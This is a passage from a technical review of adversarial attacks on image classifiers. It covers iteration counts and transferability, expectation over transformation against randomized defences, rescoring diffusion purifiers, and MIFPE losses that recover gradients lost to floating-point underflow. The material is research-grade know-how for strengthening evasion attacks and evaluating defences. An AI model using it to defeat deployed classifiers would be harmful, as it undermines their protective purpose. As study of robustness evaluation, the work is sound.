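| Untargeted momentum | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
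| Untargeted I-FGSM with RAP | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 12.3 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| Targeted I-FGSM | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Targeted MI-TI-DI | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 8.3 | 40.3 | 44.9 |

After ten iterations, RAP succeeds less than half as often as plain I-FGSM, but after 400 it is more than 20 points ahead. Although RAP computes about seven gradients per iteration in this setting, the extra computation doesn't explain its lead, since plain I-FGSM had stopped improving by 100 iterations.

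These results support the idea that broad peaks transfer better. They don't rule out overfitting, because a sharp peak may be the kind of network-specific detail that Dong and colleagues had in mind. They also don't show that I-FGSM's peaks become sharper as it runs. Testing that would require measuring the sharpness after 1, 10 and 100 iterations and comparing it with transfer at each point.

### Targeted attacks need longer

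In early tests, targeted attacks seemed almost impossible to transfer between networks. In the 2017 contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team used ten iterations to compute targeted attacks on single networks, and these attacks almost never succeeded on other networks.

Running too few iterations was a large part of the problem. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) credits Zhao and colleagues (2021) with showing that earlier evaluations had stopped too soon. With enough iterations, even I-FGSM combined with simple transfer methods reached high targeted success rates. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss that only raises the target's logit improved those rates further.

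The difference between the two losses lies in their direction. Write z_j for the logit of class j, p_j for its probability on the source and t for the target. Cross-entropy moves the image along

∇z_t − Σⱼ p_j ∇z_j

while the logit loss uses only ∇z_t. The extra term in cross-entropy pushes down whichever rival classes the source currently finds most likely. Another network may have different rivals, so that effort could be wasted there. This is a plausible reason for the gain, and it fits the overfitting account, but the formula alone doesn't prove it.

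*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) gives success rates for the logit loss combined with momentum and the same two methods of varying the image. On its easiest pair of networks, success rose from 31.4% after 20 iterations to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. On a much harder pair, it rose from 3.1% to 10.9%.

More iterations don't guarantee improvement. In the table from Qin and colleagues, the success rate of targeted I-FGSM without these additions fell from 6.5% to 5.0% between 100 and 400 iterations. *SoK* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate attacks on networks they can't inspect, ran targeted attacks for 100 iterations instead of the usual 40. Most improved, but some didn't, and an attacker can't know the best stopping point in advance.

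The conflicting findings mostly come from different settings. Transfer tends to fall when an untargeted attack on a single source model divides a fixed distance into more steps. It tends to rise with added steps when step length stays the same and the attack still has far to go, as in a targeted attack, especially if the attack varies the image at each step. With a momentum attack on a single source model, transfer often peaks early and then levels off or declines slightly.

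### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports the same levelling off for momentum and two other attacks that accumulate gradients. It attributes this to the accumulation, which can become excessive, and recommends tuning the number of iterations carefully. The paper's own attack adds source networks as it runs, so more iterations use more sources and transfer improves, much as it did when Dong and colleagues combined networks.

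*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports that I-FGSM transferred less well between networks that process video and sound as the number of iterations increased. Momentum reduced the decline, but transfer still fell when the attack ran long enough. The effect therefore isn't limited to the Inception networks of 2017.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports the longest recent test, with targeted attacks on six commercial multimodal language models, which answer in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Average success rose from 69.5% at 100 iterations to 85.5% at 300, fell to 82.5% at 400 and rose again to 84.5% at 500. Each average covers 600 attacks, so the drop after 300 iterations is 18 attacks. All six models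 showed the drop, but the partial recovery at 500 makes a real peak at 300 doubtful. The 16-point gain between 100 and 300 iterations is much harder to attribute to chance.

The evidence on current image classifiers is incomplete, because nobody appears to have repeated Dong and colleagues' experiment, from one iteration upward, with vision transformers as both source and test network. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) tested a basic attack computed on four older networks together. It fooled each of the four on at least 99.4% of images, but a vision transformer on only 32.2%. Overfitting to the four networks could explain much of that difference.

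### Accuracy that recovers behind a smoothing filter

Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, found a similar effect when the second network was the source network, a ResNet-152, with a smoothing filter in front of it. The filter was either a mean filter, which averages neighbouring pixels, or one of three filters that can preserve edges. As PGD went from 1 to 100 iterations, accuracy with the filter first fell and then recovered, while accuracy without it kept falling and settled at a low level.

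The attack that Tang and colleagues call white-box was white-box only for the bare ResNet-152. They first computed and stored adversarial versions of 39,156 ImageNet images that this network classified correctly. They then adjusted the filters on the stored images from 20-iteration attacks and kept the settings that gave the highest accuracy. Because they chose the filters after generating the images, the attack couldn't have used the filters' gradients, so it was a transfer attack on the smoothed classifier.

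That makes the result similar to those of Dong and colleagues, and different from the cases where images flipped back on the attacked network itself. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns about this kind of evaluation, in which a defence can look robust because its weaknesses differ from those of the original network, even though adversarial examples for it exist. Carlini and colleagues recommend computing attacks on the undefended network, but only as an additional check.

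The filter also suggests that the private details in this case may be fine patterns, since smoothing removes those and keeps broad ones. In the first few iterations, the attack may add enough broad change to survive the filter. Later iterations may replace some of it with a fine pattern that works better on the bare network but disappears when smoothed. Tang and colleagues likewise assume that smoothing works because adversarial images are noisier than clean ones, but they didn't measure how the noise changes during the attack.

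*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) found a comparable rise and fall in success against defended networks, using a momentum attack computed on Inception-v3. It varied the step size separately from the number of iterations, and larger steps reached high success sooner. So the point at which accuracy starts to recover behind a filter may also depend on the step size.

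The size of the recovery is uncertain because Tang and colleagues switched to a subset of 5,000 images at iteration 50 to save computing time. They say this caused a bump in their curves. Chance alone would typically shift the accuracy of a random subset of that size by at most 0.7 points, so a visible bump suggests the subset was easier than the full set. That is quite possible, since accuracy behind one of the filters ranged from below 20% for some classes to almost 100% for others. A rise in accuracy therefore counts as recovery only if it occurred entirely before the switch or entirely after it, when the images stayed the same.

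Running PGD through the filter would show whether the recovery is purely a transfer effect. This is easy with the mean filter because averaging pixels is linear, so the attack can compute the gradient exactly. If accuracy then fell and stayed low, the later iterations had been overfitting to the unfiltered network. If accuracy still recovered, the attack was losing adversarial images on the classifier it was attacking, and keeping the best image would prevent that.

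## Attacking a classifier that is itself random

Most of the networks described so far give an image the same label every time. Some defences draw new random numbers for each query, so the label can change even when the image and the network's weights stay the same. An attack on such a classifier can appear to succeed or fail by luck.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, define a randomized classifier as one that assigns each image a probability distribution over labels and draws its answer from that distribution. Its loss on an image is q, the probability that the answer is wrong. For an ordinary network, q is either 0 or 1. If an attack raises q to 0.4, an evaluator who queries the classifier once has a 40% chance of recording a success, while one who takes the most frequent label over many queries will almost always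 record a failure.

### Where the randomness comes from

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds a random preprocessing step to an ordinary ImageNet network. The defence resizes each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The network needs no retraining, and the four defended networks still classified 97.3% to 99.3% of a set of clean images correctly, compared with 100% for the same networks without the defence.

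Other defences add noise inside the network. RobustNet, for example, adds random noise before every convolutional layer, both in training and in use.

Purifying an image with a diffusion model changes it more thoroughly. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into natural-looking pictures in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the image to drown out the attacker's change, uses the model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows three visibly different outputs from the same input.

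The same study ran 100 steps of PGD against a purifier with nine denoising steps, starting from 64 correctly classified images. The measured accuracy kept varying late in the attack, which the study attributes to the purifier's randomness. With only 64 images, this variation can be large. If each image had a 50% chance of being classified correctly, accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from one check to the next, even if the attack had stopped changing the images. A rise in instantaneous accuracy on a random classifier is therefore weak evidence that the attack lost adversarial images.

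### What noise does to a sign step

Every gradient computed through such a defence is also a random sample. Take one pixel whose gradient is g on average, and suppose that each sample adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The average of K independent samples still has mean g, but its standard deviation shrinks to σ/√K. The average has the wrong sign with probability

P(wrong sign) = Φ(−|g|√K / σ)

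where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table gives this probability for pixels with strong, weak and very weak gradients compared with the noise.

| \|g\|/σ | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.08% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% | 16% | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 49.6% | 49% | 46% | 38% |

When the gradient is ten times weaker, the attack needs a hundred times as many samples for the same error rate.

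Suppose that |g|/σ stays at 0.1, the step size is ε/4 and the pixel starts at its original value. With one sample per step, the sign is wrong 46% of the time, so the pixel moves back and forth within the budget, and clipping stops it at the edges. Its long-run average position is 26% of the way from the original value to the correct edge. With 100 samples per step, the average is 94% of the way.

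Running the one-sample attack for longer doesn't help, because the pixel keeps wandering, but taking shorter steps does. With a step of ε/40, the pixel's average position is 86% of the way to the edge, which takes about 500 steps to reach. An attack with 100 samples per step and a step of ε/4 needs about six steps, or 600 gradients, so the two take similar computation. On a real network, g also changes as the image changes, and long runs of tiny steps may behave differently.

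### Averaging over the randomness

Athalye and colleagues broke randomized defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye and others had introduced a year earlier. The attack tries to change the classifier's average output over the defence's random transformations, instead of its output for one particular draw. Write f for the classifier and t for a random transformation. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

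∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

At each step, the attacker draws K transformations, computes a gradient through each one and averages the gradients. The attacker has to know which transformations the defence can draw and how often it draws each, but not which one it will draw next. This averaging, called expectation over transformation (EOT), also works when the randomness is inside the network. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) explains that random weights or activations turn the gradient into a distribution, and that EOT estimates its mean.

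Xie and colleagues judged an attack on all 12,528 patterns at once to be computationally impossible. They tested attackers who used fewer patterns, and averaged the defence's accuracy over three independent trials. The table shows the accuracy of their defended Inception-v3. The FGSM budget is 10 on the 0–255 scale. Like DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's iterated attack (C&W) looks for a small change that causes an error.

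| Patterns used by the attacker | FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended network) | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| 21 | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

Using a single fixed pattern barely helped the attacker, but using 21 patterns lowered accuracy under C&W by more than 34 points. Xie and colleagues still interpreted the last row as a success for the defence. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), even though each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label.

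According to the sign formula, the attacker's error depends on K and on how much the gradient varies between patterns, not on how many patterns there are. A modest random sample can therefore stand in for all 12,528, so the large number of patterns didn't stop the attack.

Averaging probably accounts for only part of the drop to 0%. DeepFool and C&W are designed to keep the change small, so their images may lie just beyond the decision boundary, where a slight shift or resize can restore the correct label. PGD, which Athalye and colleagues used for budgets of this kind, need not stop there. This difference may also explain why the single-step FGSM did better than the iterated attacks in the table.

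### Errors that the attack didn't cause

Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a classifier mislabels an unchanged image on 2% of queries. The probability of at least one error in 100 queries is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Suppose a random classifier labels each image correctly with 98% probability, independently on each run. An attack that checks the label at each of 100 steps and stops at the first error would be counted as successful on 87% of images without changing any pixels. Accuracy would appear to fall from 98% to 13%.

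Keeping the best image of a run and counting a success from any restart are both valid only if one wrong label proves that the image is adversarial. A random classifier may have produced that label by chance, so the evaluator has to run the classifier on the finished image again with fresh randomness.

Taking a majority vote at every step isn't enough either. Suppose an attack produces 100 candidate images, each with a probability q = 0.4 of getting a wrong label on any one query, and the evaluator queries each image 50 times. A given candidate has only a 5.7% chance of getting a wrong label on more than half of its queries, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 99.7%. It's safer to choose one candidate first and then score it with new queries.

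In some real systems, an attacker can submit the same image until it works, so any success counts. But the evaluator should then apply the same rule to clean images, which will also be misclassified if submitted enough times.

In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem by fixing the random numbers. Their classifier computes a mean and a variance for each of 512 internal values from an image, draws 100 random versions of those values and takes a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, it rejects the image if the winning class gets fewer than 33 of the 100 votes. They point out that even a clean image is likely to be rejected at least once if it is queried enough times.

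The evaluation used the same noise vectors for every attack in a series on the same image, so that the classifier always gave the same answer to the same input. Extra attempts could then succeed only by finding a better adversarial image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without rejection was 54.61% under 100 steps of PGD, 54.55% under 1,000 steps and 54.57% under ten restarts of 100 steps, so extra steps and restarts made almost no difference.

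If the vectors are fixed, an attack could in principle exploit those particular vectors and produce an image that fails when the classifier draws new ones. Checking the final images with fresh vectors would reveal this. Drawing more vectors reduces the problem, but 100 isn't enough to make it negligible. Addepalli and colleagues estimate that, with 100 draws, the classifier has a 0.0045 probability of misclassifying an image it is supposed to get right. If every repeat had that probability of error, 100 repeats would produce at least one error 36% of the time.

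They also tested EOT on this classifier. Accuracy was 54.0% under standard PGD and 54.6% when the attack averaged 100 gradients, so averaging didn't strengthen the attack, probably because the gradients had little noise. Averaging could also fail to help if the gradients had so much noise that 100 samples made little difference, as in the bottom row of the sign-error table. That is less likely here, because standard PGD had already lowered accuracy far below the clean figure of 77.7%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, only lowered it to 70.4%.

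### Averaging against noisy layers

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) found a clearer effect from EOT. It tested a RobustNet version of ResNet-20 with 88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Averaging ten gradients at each of 40 PGD steps lowered the network's accuracy by about 10% compared with standard PGD. Averaging more gradients brought diminishing returns.

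Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that RobustNet's randomness obscures its gradients and that EOT only partly recovers them. The diminishing returns from extra samples could also arise because ten samples may already give the right sign for most of the pixels that matter, in which case the remaining accuracy would reflect real robustness. But if many important pixels have |g|/σ near 0.01, the curve would look flat because going from ten samples to a hundred hardly improves the estimates of their signs. Measuring how much the gradient varies between draws would help distinguish these cases.

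Randomness in the classifier also interferes with gradient-free attacks, which should provide a check on gradient-based ones. The boundary attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network mislabels, then moves towards the original in small random steps while trying to keep the label wrong. On RobustNet, only about 20% of the starting images were still mislabelled when the main part of the attack began.

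The way the attack picks its starting image makes this worse. It tries noisy images until one is misclassified, then moves from the original towards that image and stops at the first wrong label. On a random classifier, this procedure tends to select images that were misclassified by chance, and a second query often gives the correct label. Dziedzic and Krishnan repeated the initialization until every image in a batch was adversarial, but the same problem returned during the 25,000 iterations that followed. Testing each direction several times would reduce the problem but require several times as many queries. The boundary attack's failure against RobustNet is weak evidence about how robust the network is, because the attack relied on unreliable labels.

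The counting rule also mattered in another of their experiments. They added uniform noise to the input of a CIFAR-10 network and attacked 100 images, averaging over as many noisy queries as the defence used. When the defence took the most frequent label from many queries, the attack could lower its accuracy to 0%. When the defence returned the label from a single query, accuracy stayed at about 40% or higher. A plausible reason is that the attack raised q just far enough to win the majority vote. At q = 0.6, the right label loses nearly every vote over many queries, but a single query still returns it 40% of the time.

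### Diffusion purification before and after the attack was corrected

Purifiers are harder to evaluate because the attack has to compute gradients through a long chain of denoising steps. For example, attacking a 100-step purifier for 100 iterations, with 20 samples per iteration, takes 200,000 forward passes through the diffusion model for one image. Storing all the chain's intermediate values also takes a lot of memory, so many evaluators used approximate gradients.

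These approximations are a separate problem from noise. *TARO* (2026) makes this distinction for purifiers that themselves follow a gradient to clean the image. The default software setting treats that inner gradient as a constant, which removes part of the derivative the attacker needs. EOT can't repair this because averaging reduces noise but doesn't restore the missing part of the derivative.

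Evaluators have tried several ways around the problem:

- *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), by Lee and Kim, reviewed existing evaluation methods and recommended a new procedure. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) credits them with finding that AutoAttack may not measure these defences well, and adopts their combination of PGD and EOT.
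- *NADD* (2026) describes a surrogate process in which the attack computes its gradients through fewer, longer denoising steps. It averages 20 samples per step.
- *Keep It Real* trained a second network to imitate a purifier and took gradients from the imitation. This used about 2,000 GPU-hours, and the study suspects that the imitation failed to capture the purifier's large random variation.
- *ADBM* (2024) computed full gradients with many EOT samples and attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images three times. More samples or more iterations beyond that didn't raise the success rate.

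*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) corrected both the gradient and the scoring. Its attack saves the image and the noise between denoising steps, then works backwards one step at a time, recomputing only what that step needs. The gradient is exact, and the memory for computing it no longer grows with the number of steps.

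They attacked DiffPure, a well-known purification defence whose original evaluation used an approximate gradient called the adjoint method. For scoring, they purified each finished image 50 times with fresh noise, independently of the attack. They warn that recording a success at the first random draw that breaks an image can overstate the attack's strength. They also re-scored *DiffAttack* (2023), a later attack under which the reported accuracy was much lower.

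The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The score-based purifier removes noise in a process defined in continuous time, and the DDPM purifier removes it in discrete steps.

| Purifier | Attack | As first published | One purification | 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | Adjoint method | 70.64% | – | – |
| Score-based | DiffAttack | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% |
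| Score-based | Exact gradients | – | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| DDPM | DiffAttack | 54.69% | 64.70% | 67.65% |
| DDPM | Exact gradients | – | 40.20% | 35.29% |

The original evaluation overstated the score-based purifier's robust accuracy by about 28 points. DiffAttack's published figure was much closer to the corrected one, but apparently because an overly generous count of successes made up for a weaker attack. Its images fooled the purifier far less often when Du and colleagues rescored them. The scoring rule may not explain the whole gap of 14.7 points, because Du and colleagues also report fixing problems in existing code, and the published figures may come from different test images.

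Using 50 purifications instead of one raised accuracy under DiffAttack and lowered it under the exact-gradient attack. This makes sense if averaging pushes each image towards its more common outcome. An image that a single purification mislabels 30% of the time will almost always count as correct after 50, while one that it mislabels as the same wrong class 70% of the time will almost always count as wrong. Repeated scoring therefore raises the defence's measured accuracy when the attack is weak and lowers it when the attack is strong.

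The re-scored percentages are consistent with a sample of 510 images, which would give each a standard error of about two points. For the score-based purifier under exact gradients, the differences between one purification and 50 are only a little larger than that standard error, but the DDPM results change in the same directions.

A short attack can overstate a defence's robustness even when the scoring is careful. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on web pages processed by AI agents, computing gradients through every denoising step and averaging them over the noise. Rescoring three of the defences with 32 fresh noise draws changed their robust accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Extending the attack to 180 iterations and adding a 100-iteration run of Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another. The longer attack was run on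 only 20 pages, and the reported interval for the 15-point drop was 2.5 to 30 points.

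## Rounding errors and the order of addition

A classifier without deliberate randomness still computes with limited precision, which can affect an attack in two unrelated ways. When the network is very confident, rounding can remove part or all of the loss gradient. This happens identically in every run, so repeating the attack doesn't help. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most attacks, may also add the same numbers in a different order each time, so two runs from the same starting point can get slightly different gradients and diverge.

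### How a large margin removes the gradient

With z_j and p_j again standing for the logit and probability of class j, and y for the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss J is

∇J = Σ p_j · ∇(z_j − z_y), summed over all classes j other than y

Each term raises one rival's logit relative to the correct one and is weighted by that rival's probability. If the margin is m, no rival has a probability above e⁻ᵐ. That limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ at a margin of 10 and 2 × 10⁻²² at a margin of 50.

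Tiny weights alone wouldn't hurt I-FGSM or PGD, because these attacks use only the gradient's sign, and 2 × 10⁻²² has the same sign as 2. Problems start when the computer can't store the numbers accurately. Most attacks use 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The usual code gives each rival's logit the weight p_j and the correct logit the weight p_y − 1, and these two kinds of weight round to zero at very different margins.

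| Margin | Weight of the correct logit | Weights of the rivals | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17 | Nonzero | Nonzero | Follows the true gradient |
| 17 to 87 | Exactly 0 | Nonzero | Raises rival logits, ignores the correct one |
| 87 to 103 | Exactly 0 | Few digits left, or 0 | Same as above, or no movement |
| Above about 103 | Exactly 0 | Exactly 0 | No pixel moves |

The limit of 17 comes from adding a small number to 1. With two classes, p_y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The next 32-bit number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so once e⁻ᵐ falls below half of that gap, the sum rounds to 1 and p_y − 1 becomes 0. The rivals' probabilities stay above zero at much larger margins because the computer stores them as separate small numbers. They start to lose digits below about 10⁻³⁸, at a margin of 87, and some systems replace them with zero there. Beyond a margin of 103, they are too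 small to store.

Taking the sign corrects for a gradient that is too small, but not for one with a missing term. Suppose cat is the correct class, and raising a pixel increases the "cat" logit at a rate of 3 and the "dog" logit at a rate of 1. The attack should lower this pixel, because raising it increases cat's margin over dog at a rate of 2. At a margin of 50, cat's term in the gradient has vanished and only dog's positive term remains, so the attack raises the pixel and increases the margin. At a margin of 110, every term is zero, so the sign is also zero and the attack returns its starting image.

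In practice, the gradient can vanish a little earlier, because further multiplications may shrink the weights as they pass back through the network's layers.

### Dividing the logits by their gap

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, measured how often networks reach these margins. They used the gap Δ between the two largest logits, which equals the margin when the predicted label is correct. In two networks trained with the defences TRADES and hypersphere embedding, Δ never exceeded 10. In a third, trained with a defence called neural level sets, most gaps were above 103 and many were in the thousands. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic wouldn't fix the attack on images with gaps in the thousands, since it only raises the last limit from 103 to about 744. In 16-bit arithmetic the limit is about 17.

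A network can have very large margins without being robust. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 doesn't change its predicted labels, but it turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 1,000 and makes the gradient round to zero, which is gradient masking with a purely numerical cause.

Yu and Xu's remedy, called MIFPE, is to divide the logits by the gap before computing cross-entropy:

MIFPE loss = J(T · z / Δ, y), with T = 1

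MIFPE divides the logits by Δ, the gap between the two largest, and the code treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. After the division, the two largest logits are always exactly 1 apart. For example, logits of 300, 180 and 60, with the correct class first, have a gap of 120, so ordinary cross-entropy gives a gradient of zero. MIFPE turns them into 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and every term in the gradient is large enough to compute accurately.

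They compared MIFPE with cross-entropy and with the untargeted version of AutoAttack's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. The DLR loss divides the negative margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. It contains no exponentials, so its weights don't underflow. Each attack ran for 100 iterations with momentum and a shrinking step size, and kept the best image it found. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column gives the best RobustBench result, which used at least 4,900 iterations.

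| Defence | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | MIFPE | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.12 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.14 | 61.43 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.21 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.34 | 45.75 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |

With cross-entropy, the attack on the neural-level-sets network barely lowered its accuracy. MIFPE lowered it by 39 points more and almost reached the best known result. After a single FGSM step, accuracy was 49.76% with MIFPE and 79.83% without it. (The caption of that comparison names TRADES, but the figures match the neural-level-sets network.) The network therefore had a useful gradient that the loss calculation was discarding.

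Using the negative margin as the loss also recovers that gradient. It gave 40.07% on the same network, practically the same result as MIFPE, because this loss has no exponentials either.

### A formula for the scaling factor

Yu and Xu chose T = 1 from experiments. In July 2025, Yu and colleagues derived a value instead and called the resulting loss T-MIFPE. They considered an untargeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded and sorted the logits so that z₁ is the largest. With the logits multiplied by c = t/Δ, the most important part of the gradient is

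c · (1 − p₁) · ∇(z₂ − z₁)

They assumed that rounding adds an error of up to a fixed size, 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic. The relative error is then smallest when c(1 − p₁) is largest. Write B for the sum of e^(c(z_j − z₁)) over all classes, and S for the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z₁. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

B and S depend on t, so the attack has to solve this equation numerically. The logits change as the attack proceeds, so it recalculates t* before every step. Once the label is wrong, c(1 − p₁) is replaced by c·p₁, which keeps growing with t. The attack then uses the largest t at which the correct class's probability doesn't underflow, with a minimum of 1.

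A two-class example suggests that the new factor can't improve much on the old one. In this example, c(1 − p₁) is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. The peak is only 3.5% higher than the value at t = 1, so the limit on the relative error hardly changes.

The assumption of a fixed error is also pessimistic. It fits the calculation of p_y − 1, where the computer subtracts numbers close to 1. But the error in a floating-point number is usually proportional to its size, so a weight of 10⁻²⁰ can have the same relative precision as a weight of 0.5.

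Their experiments confirm that the gain is small. The table shows robust accuracy (%), with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset and defence | Cross-entropy | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TRADES | 93.69 | 94.49 | 93.63 | 93.62 | 92.71 |
| MNIST, adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 93.06 | 93.63 | 93.08 | 93.07 | 90.85 |
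| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.12 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | 47.69 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial weight perturbation | 33.09 | 31.13 | 29.32 | 29.28 | 28.86 |

Across 23 networks for these three datasets, T-MIFPE lowered accuracy by at most 0.19 points more than MIFPE, and usually by a few hundredths. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.01 points is one image. Yu and colleagues used a single random seed, and another random start could easily change the outcome for a few images. On two ImageNet networks, T-MIFPE did slightly worse than MIFPE.

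The 2025 paper claims that both losses consistently beat cross-entropy, but cross-entropy is ahead by 0.01 or 0.02 points in the second row of the table. The comparison with the older losses also isn't quite like for like, because the paper probably reused the cross-entropy and DLR results from 2023. Those figures match to the last digit wherever a network appears in both papers, although the 2025 paper describes a different step-size schedule.

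Even with its numerical repair, T-MIFPE left the MMA-trained network with 47.05% accuracy, more than seven points above AutoAttack's result. Something other than underflow must have stopped T-MIFPE on the additional images where AutoAttack succeeded.

### Does rounding matter when nothing underflows?

On the TRADES network, Δ stays below 10, so nothing underflows in 32-bit arithmetic. MIFPE still lowered accuracy by two points more than cross-entropy did. Yu and Xu attribute such gains to ordinary rounding errors, which they say become relatively larger as an image approaches the decision boundary.

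Their own test of precision makes it doubtful that rounding caused the failures. They repeated the PGD attack on the TRADES network in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the measured accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that higher precision is not a practical solution. But 64-bit numbers carry about 16 significant digits, compared with about seven for 32-bit numbers, so if rounding were the cause, the attack should have become noticeably stronger.

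A more likely explanation is that dividing the logits also changes the weight the attack gives each rival class. Take logits of 5.0 for the correct class and 4.9 and 4.0 for two rivals. Cross-entropy weights the nearer rival about 2.5 times as heavily as the other, so more than a quarter of the total weight goes to a class the model is unlikely to predict. MIFPE multiplies these logits by 10, which raises the ratio to about 8,100. The effect reverses far from the boundary. With logits of 10, 5 and 4, the ratio is 2.7 under cross-entropy and 1.2 under MIFPE, so MIFPE spreads its weight more evenly between the rivals. These changes would occur even with exact arithmetic.

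This could also explain Yu and Xu's plot comparing the margin during the two attacks on images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. With cross-entropy, the margin fell quickly towards zero but stayed positive. With MIFPE, it passed smoothly through zero. An attack that kept pushing towards a distant rival once it was near the boundary would behave like the first curve.

Another of their experiments supports this. They scaled the logits so that only a chosen number of classes kept a nonzero weight. The attack on the TRADES network grew stronger as that number increased, so the distribution of weight between classes matters.

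Switching the loss from cross-entropy to MIFPE strengthened the attack more than improving the step schedule did, whatever the reason. In a comparison whose figures match those for the TRADES network, the switch lowered accuracy under plain PGD from 55.46% to 53.42%. Keeping cross-entropy but adding momentum and a shrinking step lowered it only to 55.21%.

### Why the order of addition changes a sum

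Underflow depends only on the network, the image and the number format, so running the same attack again on the same machine gives the same zeros. Differences between identical runs must come from something else, such as the order in which a GPU adds numbers.

Unlike in exact arithmetic, the order of addition can change the result in floating-point arithmetic, because the computer rounds after every operation. For example, calculating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right in 32-bit floating point gives 0, because numbers of that size are 8 apart and adding 1 changes nothing. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 1.

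The differences are usually far smaller, but they don't always disappear when the computer rounds the result to fewer digits. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 10.02, about 13.163 and 0.2 in two orders. The two 32-bit sums fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so rounding them to 16 bits gives 23.391 and 23.375.

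A network computes each logit and each gradient from long sums. To save time, a GPU splits a sum between many threads, small computations that run in parallel. Each group of threads adds up its share and then adds the subtotal to a common total. If the code uses the atomicAdd operation, the GPU adds the subtotals as they become ready. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, this leaves the order undetermined and makes floating-point results vary.

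The library may also choose a different algorithm each time the program starts, because it tries several and keeps the fastest. According to PyTorch's documentation, turning off this search makes the library choose the same algorithm each time for convolutions, the main operation in many image networks. But that algorithm can still give different results for the same input unless the user also turns on a deterministic setting.

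Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders even with such settings. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the GPUs' computing units differ in number and size, so software divides the work differently, and that memory delays also differ. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) notes that the same network can therefore give the same input different labels on two GPUs. An evaluator who repeats an attack on a colleague's machine may not get the same gradients, even with the same seed.

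### A linear classifier on the decision boundary

In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) measured how much the order of addition can change a classifier's output. They used a linear classifier whose score is a sum of 1,000 products, one per input, computed in 64-bit arithmetic on an H100 GPU. They chose points exactly on its decision boundary, where the true score is 0.

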